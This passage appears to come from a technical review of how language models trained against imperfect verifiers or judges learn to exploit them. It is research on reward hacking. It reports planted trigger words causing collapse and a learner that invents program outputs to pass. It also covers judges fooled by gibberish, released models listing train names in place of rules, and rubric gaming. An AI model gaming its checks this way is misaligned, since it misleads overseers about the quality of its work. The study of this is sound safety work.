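The June 2026 version of Lin's paper reported larger losses with weaker verifiers. The main learner had two billion parameters, and the four verifiers were open Qwen models with three to eight billion. Training with each verifier raised the learner's accuracy on MathVista from 46.5% to between 52.0% and 55.7%, but lowered its accuracy on MMMU by 3.4 to 10.9 points. The larger of these losses are harder to attribute to chance than the 1.42-point loss in the revision. The two versions also used different learners, so comparing them doesn't establish that the stronger verifiers reduced the harm.

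The training loss fell during the MMMU runs even as accuracy dropped. The DPO loss doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the drop in accuracy didn't show up in it.

The June version also reported that more accurate verifiers tended to do less harm on MMMU, and advised developers to rank verifiers by accuracy instead of size. The pattern did not hold cleanly for a second learner, which had three billion parameters, and the September version omits the claim. The accuracy figures are doubtful. They come from yes/no verdicts on whether an answer is right, and one of them is 8%, when tossing a coin would give about 50%. If the verifier had been wrong 92% of the time, a developer could have reversed its verdicts and had a verifier that was right 92% of the time. A verifier that accepted everything would score 8% only if 8% of the answers were right, which is worse than guessing among four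 options. More likely, the scoring program could not read most of the verdicts and counted them as wrong, in which case the figure measures how well the verifier followed the output format.

The MathVista figures give another reason for doubt. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a yes/no accuracy of 35% there, also below the 50% expected from guessing, yet the learner gained 7.5 points from training on its scores. A more accurate verifier, at 55.5%, produced a smaller gain of 5.5 points.

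## How the learner comes to satisfy the verifier instead of the goal

Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so any feature that raises the verifier's score becomes more common too, whether or not it is related to correctness. This requires no intention to cheat and no information about the verifier beyond its scores.

Suppose 2% of a learner's answers open with a phrase that makes the verifier accept anything, and the verifier accepts half of all other answers. In a simple model of selection, each update multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The odds of an answer containing the phrase therefore double with every update. After five updates, 40% of answers contain it, and after ten, 95% do. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO follows an equation of the same family, which biologists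 use to describe natural selection. Most of the evidence on this process comes from reinforcement learning, not preference pairs.

### Defining reward hacking

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let V(π) be the average verifier score of a learner π, and T(π) its average true score. The two scores are hackable over a set of possible learners if the set contains two learners, π and π′, such that

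V(π) > V(π′) and T(π) < T(π′)

A set of learners may contain a pair, π′ and π, such that changing from π′ to π raises the verifier's score and lowers the true score. If the set contains no such pair, the scores are unhackable.

Very few imperfect verifiers meet this standard. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem: if the set of learners is broad enough to allow small changes in every direction, a verifier that distinguishes between learners at all is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true score does.

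A learner can raise its verifier score while giving fewer right answers, even if the verifier never scores a wrong answer above the right one. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the verifier gives 1 to the right answer, 0.9 to a wrong answer with a polished explanation and 0 to a bare wrong answer. A learner that gives the right answer half the time and the bare wrong one otherwise has a verifier score of 0.5 and a true score of 0.5. If it changes to 40% right answers and 60% polished wrong ones, its verifier score rises to 0.94 and its true score falls to 0.4. Because the verifier score is an average over all answers, the gain from polishing wrong answers hides the loss from giving fewer right ones.

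The definition covers what could happen, which may be much worse than what happens in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two models, the reference model and the best possible learner under the current reward. This narrower version can be tested in practice by checking whether the true score has fallen below its starting value while the verifier's score has risen.

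That test misses runs in which the true score rises a little and then stalls while the verifier's score keeps climbing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead looks for a widening gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's, since a fixed bias in either judge can't widen the gap. Random false positives don't widen it either while the learner is improving. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, a learner that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 92%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to two.

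*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that as a learner trained against a learned reward, its true score typically rose at first and then fell. In 2024, Rafailov and others reported a similar pattern with DPO and related losses.

### Random errors

Let J be the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, and random errors narrow it.

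Rad and colleagues derive how p, the learner's chance of answering a question wrongly, changes during GRPO training. In the simplest case,

dp/dt = −η · (J / s) · p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time, η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the verifier's scores. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Wrong answers become rarer if J is above 0 and more common if J is below 0. At J = 0, the learner doesn't change on average. The last factor is largest when the learner is right about half the time. It is zero when the learner is never right, because training then has no right answers to reinforce.

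They tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They ran each program on a test suite and then changed some of the verdicts at random. The learner solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems before training. These are the results after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs:

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
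|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The learner improved, stalled or got worse as the theory predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 may be partly an artefact, because the training software scored answers over the length limit as 0. This added false negatives and lowered J further.

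The two verifiers with J at 0.3 led to different results, which the equation can explain by their different values of s. For a question that the learner gets right 13% of the time, J/s is about 1.55 if the verifier's only errors are rejecting right answers, and 0.68 if its only errors are accepting wrong ones. Learning should therefore start more than twice as fast with the verifier that rejects right answers. GRPO divides by s, so it gives extra weight to a pass when passes are rare.

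In Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, provided J is above 0. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every run with errors was still behind the clean run when training stopped. The result also holds only without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With the penalty, random errors also lower the final accuracy, because training at the optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β). With β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000 for a perfect verifier, 148 for J = 0.5 and 2.7 for J = 0.1.

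Some learners tolerate a lot of random error in the verifier. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems and sometimes inverted the test results for all the answers to a question at once. When they did this up to 20% of the time, the learner's average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached without inversions. At 30% the score was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

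The title makes a stronger claim than the data support. At a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems. Inverting a whole group is also a mild error. It reverses the update for that question, but the errors are new each time the question comes up, so correct updates outnumber reversed ones. Inverting single answers did more harm. At a 10% error rate, the learner's best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole groups and 90.0% with no errors. The experiment did not test errors that repeat on the same kind of answer, as a frozen verifier's often would.

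Tolerance of verifier errors also varies between learners. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards inverted on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none inverted. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J was still 0.4. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so results from Qwen alone may understate the harm from verifier errors.

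### Planted errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding them to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two learners for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four answers to each of 64 new questions per update. The table gives percentage accuracy on 500 fresh questions.

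| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
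| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a format, the learner first stopped using the format and then learned arithmetic as usual. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that the language detector misread. Both then improved at the task. In one case the harm went beyond delay, and OLMo finished 13.5 points below the clean run when half of its right answers were rejected at random.

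Accepting near misses led to a plateau. By about the 50th update, the verifier was accepting almost every answer, right or wrong. GRPO learns from differences between scores, so it had almost nothing left to learn from. The learners had improved by then, but perhaps by less than it appears from the table. Before training, Qwen already got 53.3% right at a temperature of 0.6, compared with 20.6% at the training temperature of 1.0. Much of the rise to 69.2% could come from more consistent sampling rather than better arithmetic.

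The two trigger words had very different effects because each led the learner to answer in a different way. With "Certainly", the learner began with the word and worked through the sum as before. With "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, since it couldn't run code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The verifier accepted these answers, so training led the learner to make up results where it had previously done the arithmetic.

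The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. In one test, Egashira and colleagues cut the range of accepted near misses in half, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above or only below the correct answer. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the learners ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the training now pushed all answers in one direction.

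### Why some errors lead to collapse

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The first is how often the learner produces the trigger before training. The second is the *conditional advantage*, which is positive if the trigger tends to accompany right answers and negative if it tends to accompany wrong ones. To calculate it, they take each answer's true score (not the verifier's), subtract the average true score of the answers to the same question, and divide by the standard deviation. They then average the results over all answers that contain the trigger.

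They tested about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers, with a separate training run for each. In each run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of answers at first | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
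| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases are part of normal working, as in "add 740.756 to the result". They spread along with right answers, so even the rarer one became common. Accuracy levelled off once nearly every answer passed the verifier. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, which the learner began repeating over and over without giving an answer.

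"Let me verify" was about as bad a sign as "reason step by" but less than half as common, and it disappeared during training. It may have been too rare to spread much before the learner got better at arithmetic. An answer with the phrase always passes, while other answers pass only if they are right, so the phrase helps less as the learner improves.

Other tests support the idea that an error harms a learner only if the learner can reach it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that planted error had no effect. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain range of lengths, most learners triggered the error fairly rarely, and it only delayed them. When the verifier accepted "python" only 80% of the time, the learners no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they stopped exploiting the error.

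The same error can also affect learners differently. Accepting near misses caused a plateau in the original two learners but a collapse at nearly every tolerance in the instruction-trained one. A developer therefore can't learn much about a verifier's safety without testing it on answers from the learner being trained.

The main results held up in three repeat runs, with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter learner. But they all come from one arithmetic task, and most real verifiers have several errors that interact.

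### Mixing in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one for some of the updates. When they did this for one update in ten, training runs that had plateaued were only delayed. This only slowed the collapse caused by "python", but using the perfect verifier for every second update prevented it.

Even in the successful runs, the learner usually kept producing the trigger. It learned to combine the trigger with correct working, which both verifiers accepted. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and so had no further influence, while the perfect verifier continued to reward right answers. The faulty verifier's false-positive rate rose to nearly 100%, even though the learner was doing well.

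### Judges that learners fooled

Learners also find errors that nobody planted. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using an answer checker and a language-model judge that reconsidered the answers the checker rejected. They first fine-tuned the judge, which raised the share of right answers it recovered from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. After about 450 updates, the training score rose sharply while the true score, as measured by GPT-4o, began to fall. The learner was answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The checker rejected these answers, but the judge then accepted them.

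The best version of this learner averaged 55.6% on six mathematics tests, barely above the 55.0% reached with the answer checker alone. With the original judge, the learner reached 57.3%. That judge also accepted a wrong answer made of empty symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suspect that their learner was too weak to exploit this flaw. A third judge, trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, showed no sign of being hacked, and its scores stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout.

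Plesner and colleagues saw a similar result when they replaced their programming tests with judges that predicted the test results. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the learner's true score peaked at 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the score the judge gave it rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score reached 87.1% and stayed there. They trained only one learner with each judge, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

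Whether a learner finds an error in the verifier can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues trained ten learners on mathematics with the same pass/fail judge and different random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers.

### A logic checker that tested only the labels

Strict, rule-based verifiers can have the same problem if they check the wrong thing. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the rule labelled those trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

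They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 updates, one with this checker and the other with a stricter checker. The stricter checker renamed the trains before applying the rule, so a real rule still worked but a list of names failed. In the run with the first checker, the scores from both checkers rose together until about update 250. Then the first checker's score kept climbing while the stricter checker's score levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

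Released models did this on these puzzles too. GPT-5-nano gave lists instead of rules on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while GPT-5 did so on only one. GPT-4o and other models without this kind of reinforcement learning never did. OLMo-3 32B never did either, but OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training for longer, did so on 13 of 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that named train cars one by one. Helff and colleagues worry that training may favour hiding the shortcut, but the checker would also have accepted a plain list, so hiding it earned no extra reward.

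### Rubric judges

When a judge scores answers against a rubric, the learner can exploit either the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then scored the learner's answers against the same rubrics.

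Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three stronger models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the learner trained with the weak judge peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while the learner trained with the strong judge kept improving.

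The weak judge's mistakes became more frequent during training, but they stayed the same in kind. About a third came from giving credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, another third from treating something unstated as stated, and the rest from accepting a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. In this case, learners seem to have produced more of the kinds of answer that judges already graded wrongly, without finding new ways to earn undeserved credit.

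Even with the strong judge, the learner came to satisfy the rubric at the expense of other qualities. On medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained learner's answer 85.8% of the time when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer 78.4% of the time when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained learner gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

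The rubrics themselves may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. The learner wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Even a judge that applied the rubrics perfectly would have rewarded much of this. The evidence is correlational, though. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test rubrics with more penalties, and they ran each setup only once.

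### Effects outside the trained task

Training on a faulty score can damage abilities that the verifier never tests. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics without correcting for verifier errors, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Mathematics scores alone would not have revealed this decline.

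Hacking can also pass from one model to another through training data. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, six models were first trained on another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. They were then trained with reinforcement learning in a setting where they could overwrite the tests. Two of the six began hacking within 100 updates, and their true scores collapsed. Of eight models that did not get the earlier training, two also learned to hack, but their true scores levelled off rather than collapsing.

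A more serious possibility is that a model that learns to cheat in training will misbehave in unrelated ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) links wider misbehaviour to hacking learned in the kind of reinforcement learning that companies use for real products. Helff and colleagues cite it alongside other work on open cheating, such as overwriting tests or ending a program early to get a passing score. A learner that only writes "Certainly" more often is doing something much milder, which may not carry the same risk.

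### Preference pairs

The same basic selection process should occur with preference pairs. DPO makes a feature more common if it appears more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and pairing the best answer with the worst can make that difference large. If 5% of a learner's answers have a feature that always earns the top score, the feature will appear in 19% of chosen answers when there are four answers per question, and in 56% when there are sixteen. It will appear in almost none of the rejected answers.

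The J threshold should also hold for DPO, at least for the direction of the first updates. Suppose the verifier accepts a right answer to a question with probability A and a wrong answer to the same question with probability B. If its errors are random, it accepts only the right answer with probability A(1 − B), which gives a correct pair, and only the wrong one with probability B(1 − A), which gives a reversed pair. The difference is A − B, which is J, so correct pairs outnumber reversed ones exactly when J is above 0. But DPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so Rad and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm than false negatives may not apply.

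A plateau would probably look different. Once a pass/fail verifier accepts every answer, no question has both a passing and a failing answer, so the loop has no pairs left to train on. A judge that gives graded scores would still rank some answers above others, and training would continue on whatever small differences remained.

It is harder to say whether collapse would happen as easily. In reinforcement learning, a trigger can spread within a few dozen updates. With plain DPO, a trigger missing from the current batch of pairs can't be rewarded until the learner writes a new batch. This should slow the process, but every pair that contains a trigger already in the batch still reinforces it at full strength.

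Egashira et al., Huang et al., Helff et al. and Mahmoud et al. all used reinforcement learning, so their results don't establish how often a trigger must appear before DPO amplifies it, or how many pairs from a perfect checker would be enough to prevent a collapse. One update in two was enough for the "python" trigger with DAPO, but there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for pairs.

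## What repeated rounds do when the verifier never changes

Over many rounds, a frozen verifier's random errors partly cancel, but its systematic errors push the learner in the same direction each time. Each round starts from the learner the previous round produced, so these shifts add up, and a bias too small to matter in one round can have a large effect over ten.

The learner may still improve at first. If it starts far from the goal, moving towards answers the verifier ranks highly will usually also bring it closer to the goal. The harm begins later, when the learner has little left to learn from the verifier except the verifier's bias.

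### A linear model of the loop

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this process for linear regression, where an output y is a weighted sum of inputs x plus random noise. The learner first estimates the weights from a small amount of real data. In each round, it generates new data from its current estimate, the verifier accepts or rejects each point, and the learner re-estimates the weights from the accepted points alone.

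The verifier has its own set of weights, θ_c, which is its centre. It accepts a point if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

where a smaller r makes the verifier stricter and σ_c allows for noise. The true weights, θ*, lie within a distance r of the centre, so the verifier is right about the range but may be wrong about the middle. The distance between θ_c and θ* is its bias.

Filtering removes some of the random error in the learner's estimate, but it adds error if the filter is off-centre. With only one weight to estimate, the expected squared error after one round, in units of the noise variance, is roughly

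m₂/n₁ + m₂²/n₀ + m₁²

Here n₀ is the number of real data points and n₁ is the number of accepted ones. m₂ is the share of the noise variance that remains after filtering, and m₁ is the average shift the filter causes, which is 0 if the filter is centred on the truth. The error before the round was 1/n₀.

Suppose the filter accepts values within 1.8 standard deviations of its centre, which makes m₂ about 0.69. With 100 real points and 800 accepted ones, a round with an unbiased verifier cuts the squared error by 43%. If the verifier is biased, the round helps only while the verifier's centre is within about 0.2 standard deviations of the truth. With 10,000 real points and 80,000 accepted ones, that limit falls to about 0.02. So the more accurate the learner is at the start, the more accurate the verifier must be for the round to help.

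The main theorem covers many rounds. If θ_k is the learner's estimate after k rounds, then

E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ · E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + sampling noise

for some ρ between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks towards zero as k grows, and the second vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps increasing. The learner therefore converges to the verifier's centre, and the true weights appear nowhere in the formula. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the learner gets there but not where it ends up. Generating more data doesn't change the destination either.

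### Three good rounds, then worse ones

A one-dimensional example shows how improvement turns into harm. Suppose the truth is 0, the verifier's centre is 1 and the learner starts at −2. Each round moves the learner 30% of the remaining distance to the centre.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's position | −2 | −1.1 | −0.47 | −0.03 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1 |
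| Distance from the truth | 2 | 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Distance from the verifier's centre | 3 | 2.1 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0 |

The learner improves for three rounds and almost reaches the truth, then moves past it and gets worse in every later round, even though the verifier does not change. The learner gets closer to the verifier's centre in every round, so by that measure it appears to improve throughout.

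This learner still ends up closer to the truth than it began, but the same verifier can harm a learner that starts closer to the truth. A learner that started at −0.5 would improve for one round, to −0.05, then get worse and end up twice as far from the truth as it started. One that started at 0.5 would get worse from the first round.

Even a lenient verifier can close 30% of the gap per round. If the learner's answers have a standard deviation of 1, a filter that accepts everything within 1.8 of the filter's centre closes about 30% of a small gap each round. Once the learner is at the centre, the filter accepts 93% of its answers. The constant rate in the table is a simplification, because this kind of filter closes a larger share of the gap when the learner is further away.

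### Simulations, digit images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues first checked the theorem with simulated data. Over 60 rounds, the number of accepted points grew from 100 to 5,500, and the learner settled at the biased verifier's centre instead of at the truth. It settled there sooner when the verifier was stricter.

The researchers then trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits. The verifier was a second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the verifier scored the generator's images, and the generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. The researchers measured the results with Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. With the strongest verifier, FID improved quickly and then levelled off, with a best value of 21.17. A generator trained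 on all 60,000 real images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers, FID stopped improving earlier or got worse. When the generator was first trained on all 60,000 images instead of 500, filtering no longer improved FID, as the theory would predict for a learner that is already good.

A second measure, the negative evidence lower bound (ELBO), comes closer to the reversal in the worked example. This measure of coverage, which is higher when a generator accounts poorly for real images it has not seen, improved for roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. It ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. Three runs with very different amounts of generated data finished at about the same value. The verifier rewarded realistic-looking digits, so the digits became sharper and FID, a measure of visual quality, kept improving even as coverage worsened.

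In the third experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote summaries of news articles, and the verifier scored each one by how many words it shared with a human-written summary. The model then trained on the top-scoring 12.5% of its summaries. Over 15 rounds, its test score rose and then levelled off, while the score of a model trained without filtering stayed near its starting value. However, the test used the same word-overlap measure as the verifier, so the verifier had no bias relative to the test. The experiment could therefore show improvement from filtering but not the harm from a biased verifier.

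### Strictness and variety

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) removes the verifier's bias to study the other settings. The verifier has the correct value for each generated data point and accepts the point if its error is at most δ. Even then, stricter checking doesn't always help, because a smaller δ removes more of the learner's original error but leaves less data to train on. If training updates only some of the weights, as many lightweight fine-tuning methods do, prediction error can fall and then rise again as δ shrinks.

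Some randomness in the generated data also helps. If the learner's answers vary little compared with its error, the verifier mostly accepts points that the learner already fitted well, and training on them has little effect. Sheen and Zhou compare this randomness to the sampling temperature of a language model. When δ is small compared with the randomness and training updates all the weights, each round shrinks what remains of the learner's initial error by at least a constant factor, but when δ is large, the error can't shrink quickly.

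If a verifier's centre is wrong, a strict verifier is more dangerous than a lenient one. In the worked example, suppose the filter accepted only values within 0.5 of its centre and the learner's answers had a standard deviation of 1. Only 0.6% of the learner's first answers would pass, but training on them would move the learner from −2 to 0.79, past the truth, in a single round. A developer who saved one copy per round would have no good copy to go back to.

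### From filtered data to preference pairs

The theorem assumes a much simpler setting than language-model training. In that setting, one correct set of weights exists and the learner can represent it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model to converge to. Their learner also fits all the accepted data equally and ignores the rejected data, whereas a DPO learner raises the probability of one answer relative to another.

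Pairing the best answer with the worst may make the problem worse. When a filter has limits on both sides, the learner can settle at a centre between them. Yi and colleagues prove that with a limit on only one side, the learner drifts without bound. A judge that ranks the longer of any two answers higher works much like a one-sided filter, because it sets no upper limit on length. With a one-sided filter, the drift at least slows down, since nearly every answer passes once the learner is far from the limit. Pairing has no such slowing effect. If the verifier's scores are normally distributed, the highest of four is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, wherever the mean is, so the push would continue for as long as the learner's answers varied.

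*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* has a theorem that applies more directly to DPO. As *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows, if each round uses the previous learner π_k as its reference model, then

KL(π* ‖ π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_k) − KL(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k)

where KL is the divergence between two distributions and π* is the best possible learner according to whatever supplies the preferences. Every round that changes the learner at all brings it closer to π*. In a loop with a frozen verifier, π* is the learner that the verifier scores highest, right or wrong. The proof assumes that each round fully solves its training objective, which a few passes over a batch of pairs won't do. It therefore supports the direction of travel in the linear model, but says little about how many rounds real training would take.

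### Resetting the reference model

DPO's reference model limits how far the learner can move, but many loops replace the reference with the latest learner after every round. The limit then applies to each round, not to the total change across rounds.

In theory, a round of training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(score/β), before rescaling. If the reference is always the original model, the optimum is the same in every round. If the reference is the previous round's learner, the factors multiply, reaching e^(k × score/β) after k rounds. With β at 0.5, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7 in one round. If the reference is replaced with the latest learner after each round, the factor after five rounds is about 22,000, the same as in one round with β at 0.1, so a developer who chose 0.5 as a precaution would have lost most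 of the protection it gave.

*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a related problem with using the learner as the next round's reference. If wrong pairs have pulled the learner away from what people want, the next round's loss will contain the same bias. The paper argues that such errors can grow over rounds and make performance fluctuate.

However, keeping the original reference can lower scores. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), learners with an updated reference outscored those with a fixed one by a wide margin. According to the paper, updating the reference in effect maximizes the reward with no penalty for distance from the original. This helps when the reward is accurate, but it makes updating the reference risky when the reward is not. The variety of the learner's answers also fell rapidly, which in Sheen and Zhou's model would make later rounds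 less able to correct mistakes.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that as the learner moves away from a fixed reference, the log-ratios in the loss become large and the updates noisy. Its method resets the reference only when the divergence between the two models passes a threshold. This leads to fewer resets but doesn't limit the total distance the learner can move, because it can cross the threshold again after each reset.

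Another option is to restart the learner each round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* tested this with a four-billion-parameter model that had picked up a personality trait. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the previous cycle's model and the rejected answers from the original model. Training always restarted from the original model, which also served as the reference. The paper reports two traits for this design, misanthropy and one labelled "lucky", and neither grew stronger over the cycles. No verifier scored these answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether restarts would limit a verifier's bias. Restarts would at least stop changes to the weights from accumulating, but the pairs would still come from a learner that the verifier had already influenced.

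### Answers the verifier was never good at judging

The linear model assumes that the verifier applies one rule with one fixed bias. A real verifier's accuracy depends on the answers it judges, and training changes those answers. Suppose a verifier gives higher scores to longer answers, and the learner's first answers run from 100 to 300 words, with the longer ones more complete. A test on those answers would find few errors. After several rounds, most answers might run to 600 words, and the extra length might be padding. The verifier would still score the longest answers highest, so its error rate would be much higher.

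*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this shift as the main reason not to treat a reward model as a fixed authority. The clearest measurement comes from reinforcement learning, where Mahmoud and colleagues used a weak judge that gave more and more undeserved credit during training, although the judge stayed the same.

Resetting the reference can add to this kind of drift. A fixed reference keeps the learner near the answers it gave at the start, and a developer probably tested the verifier on those answers. Resets remove that restraint, so the learner can move toward answers on which nobody has measured the verifier's accuracy.

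### Accuracy over several rounds

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the true score rises and then falls when the learned reward is fixed, as Gao and colleagues also found. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from single long training runs rather than separate rounds of preference pairs.

The June 2026 version of Lin's paper includes one such chain. The learner went through three rounds with a frozen verifier and a new set of pairs each time, and its accuracy was 51.5%, 56.0% and 58.0%. This is evidence that a frozen verifier can keep helping beyond the first round, but it is weak evidence about what happens later. Lin used two random seeds and 200 evaluation questions, so the last gain is about four questions, and the standard error of each accuracy is around 3.5 points. The gains also got smaller, which could mean that the learner was approaching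 a plateau or about to get worse, or could be chance. The learner in the worked example also improved in each of the first three rounds. The September version of the paper leaves multi-round training to future work.

Longer chains with an answer key as the verifier show only small declines. Zhang's learner, fine-tuned on solutions with the right final answer, lost only 0.8 points between its best round and its last. So did the Llama learner that Rao and colleagues trained with DPO on 16 samples per question. An answer key has little bias about final answers, so these runs are a mild test of how a verifier's errors build up. A judge without a key could be much less accurate, but no comparable chain of ten or more DPO rounds has used one.

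### Updating the verifier

Retraining a stale verifier on the learner's latest answers may help, depending on where the new labels come from. The next table extends the worked example. In the second column, the verifier stays frozen. In the third, labels from outside the loop halve the verifier's bias after each round. In the fourth, the verifier learns from the learner, and its centre moves in the same direction as the learner but only a fifth as far.

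| Round | Frozen verifier | Bias halves each round | Verifier follows the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 2 | −0.47 | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| 3 | −0.03 | −0.36 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.28 | −0.21 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.13 | 0.80 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1.75 |

With good outside labels, the learner approaches the truth and stays there. But at round 3 it is further from the truth than with the frozen verifier, because the frozen verifier's bias happened to speed up the learner's early progress. Anyone who stopped the comparison at round 3 would therefore choose the wrong design. With a verifier that follows the learner, the final error is 1.75, which is worse than if the verifier were never updated.

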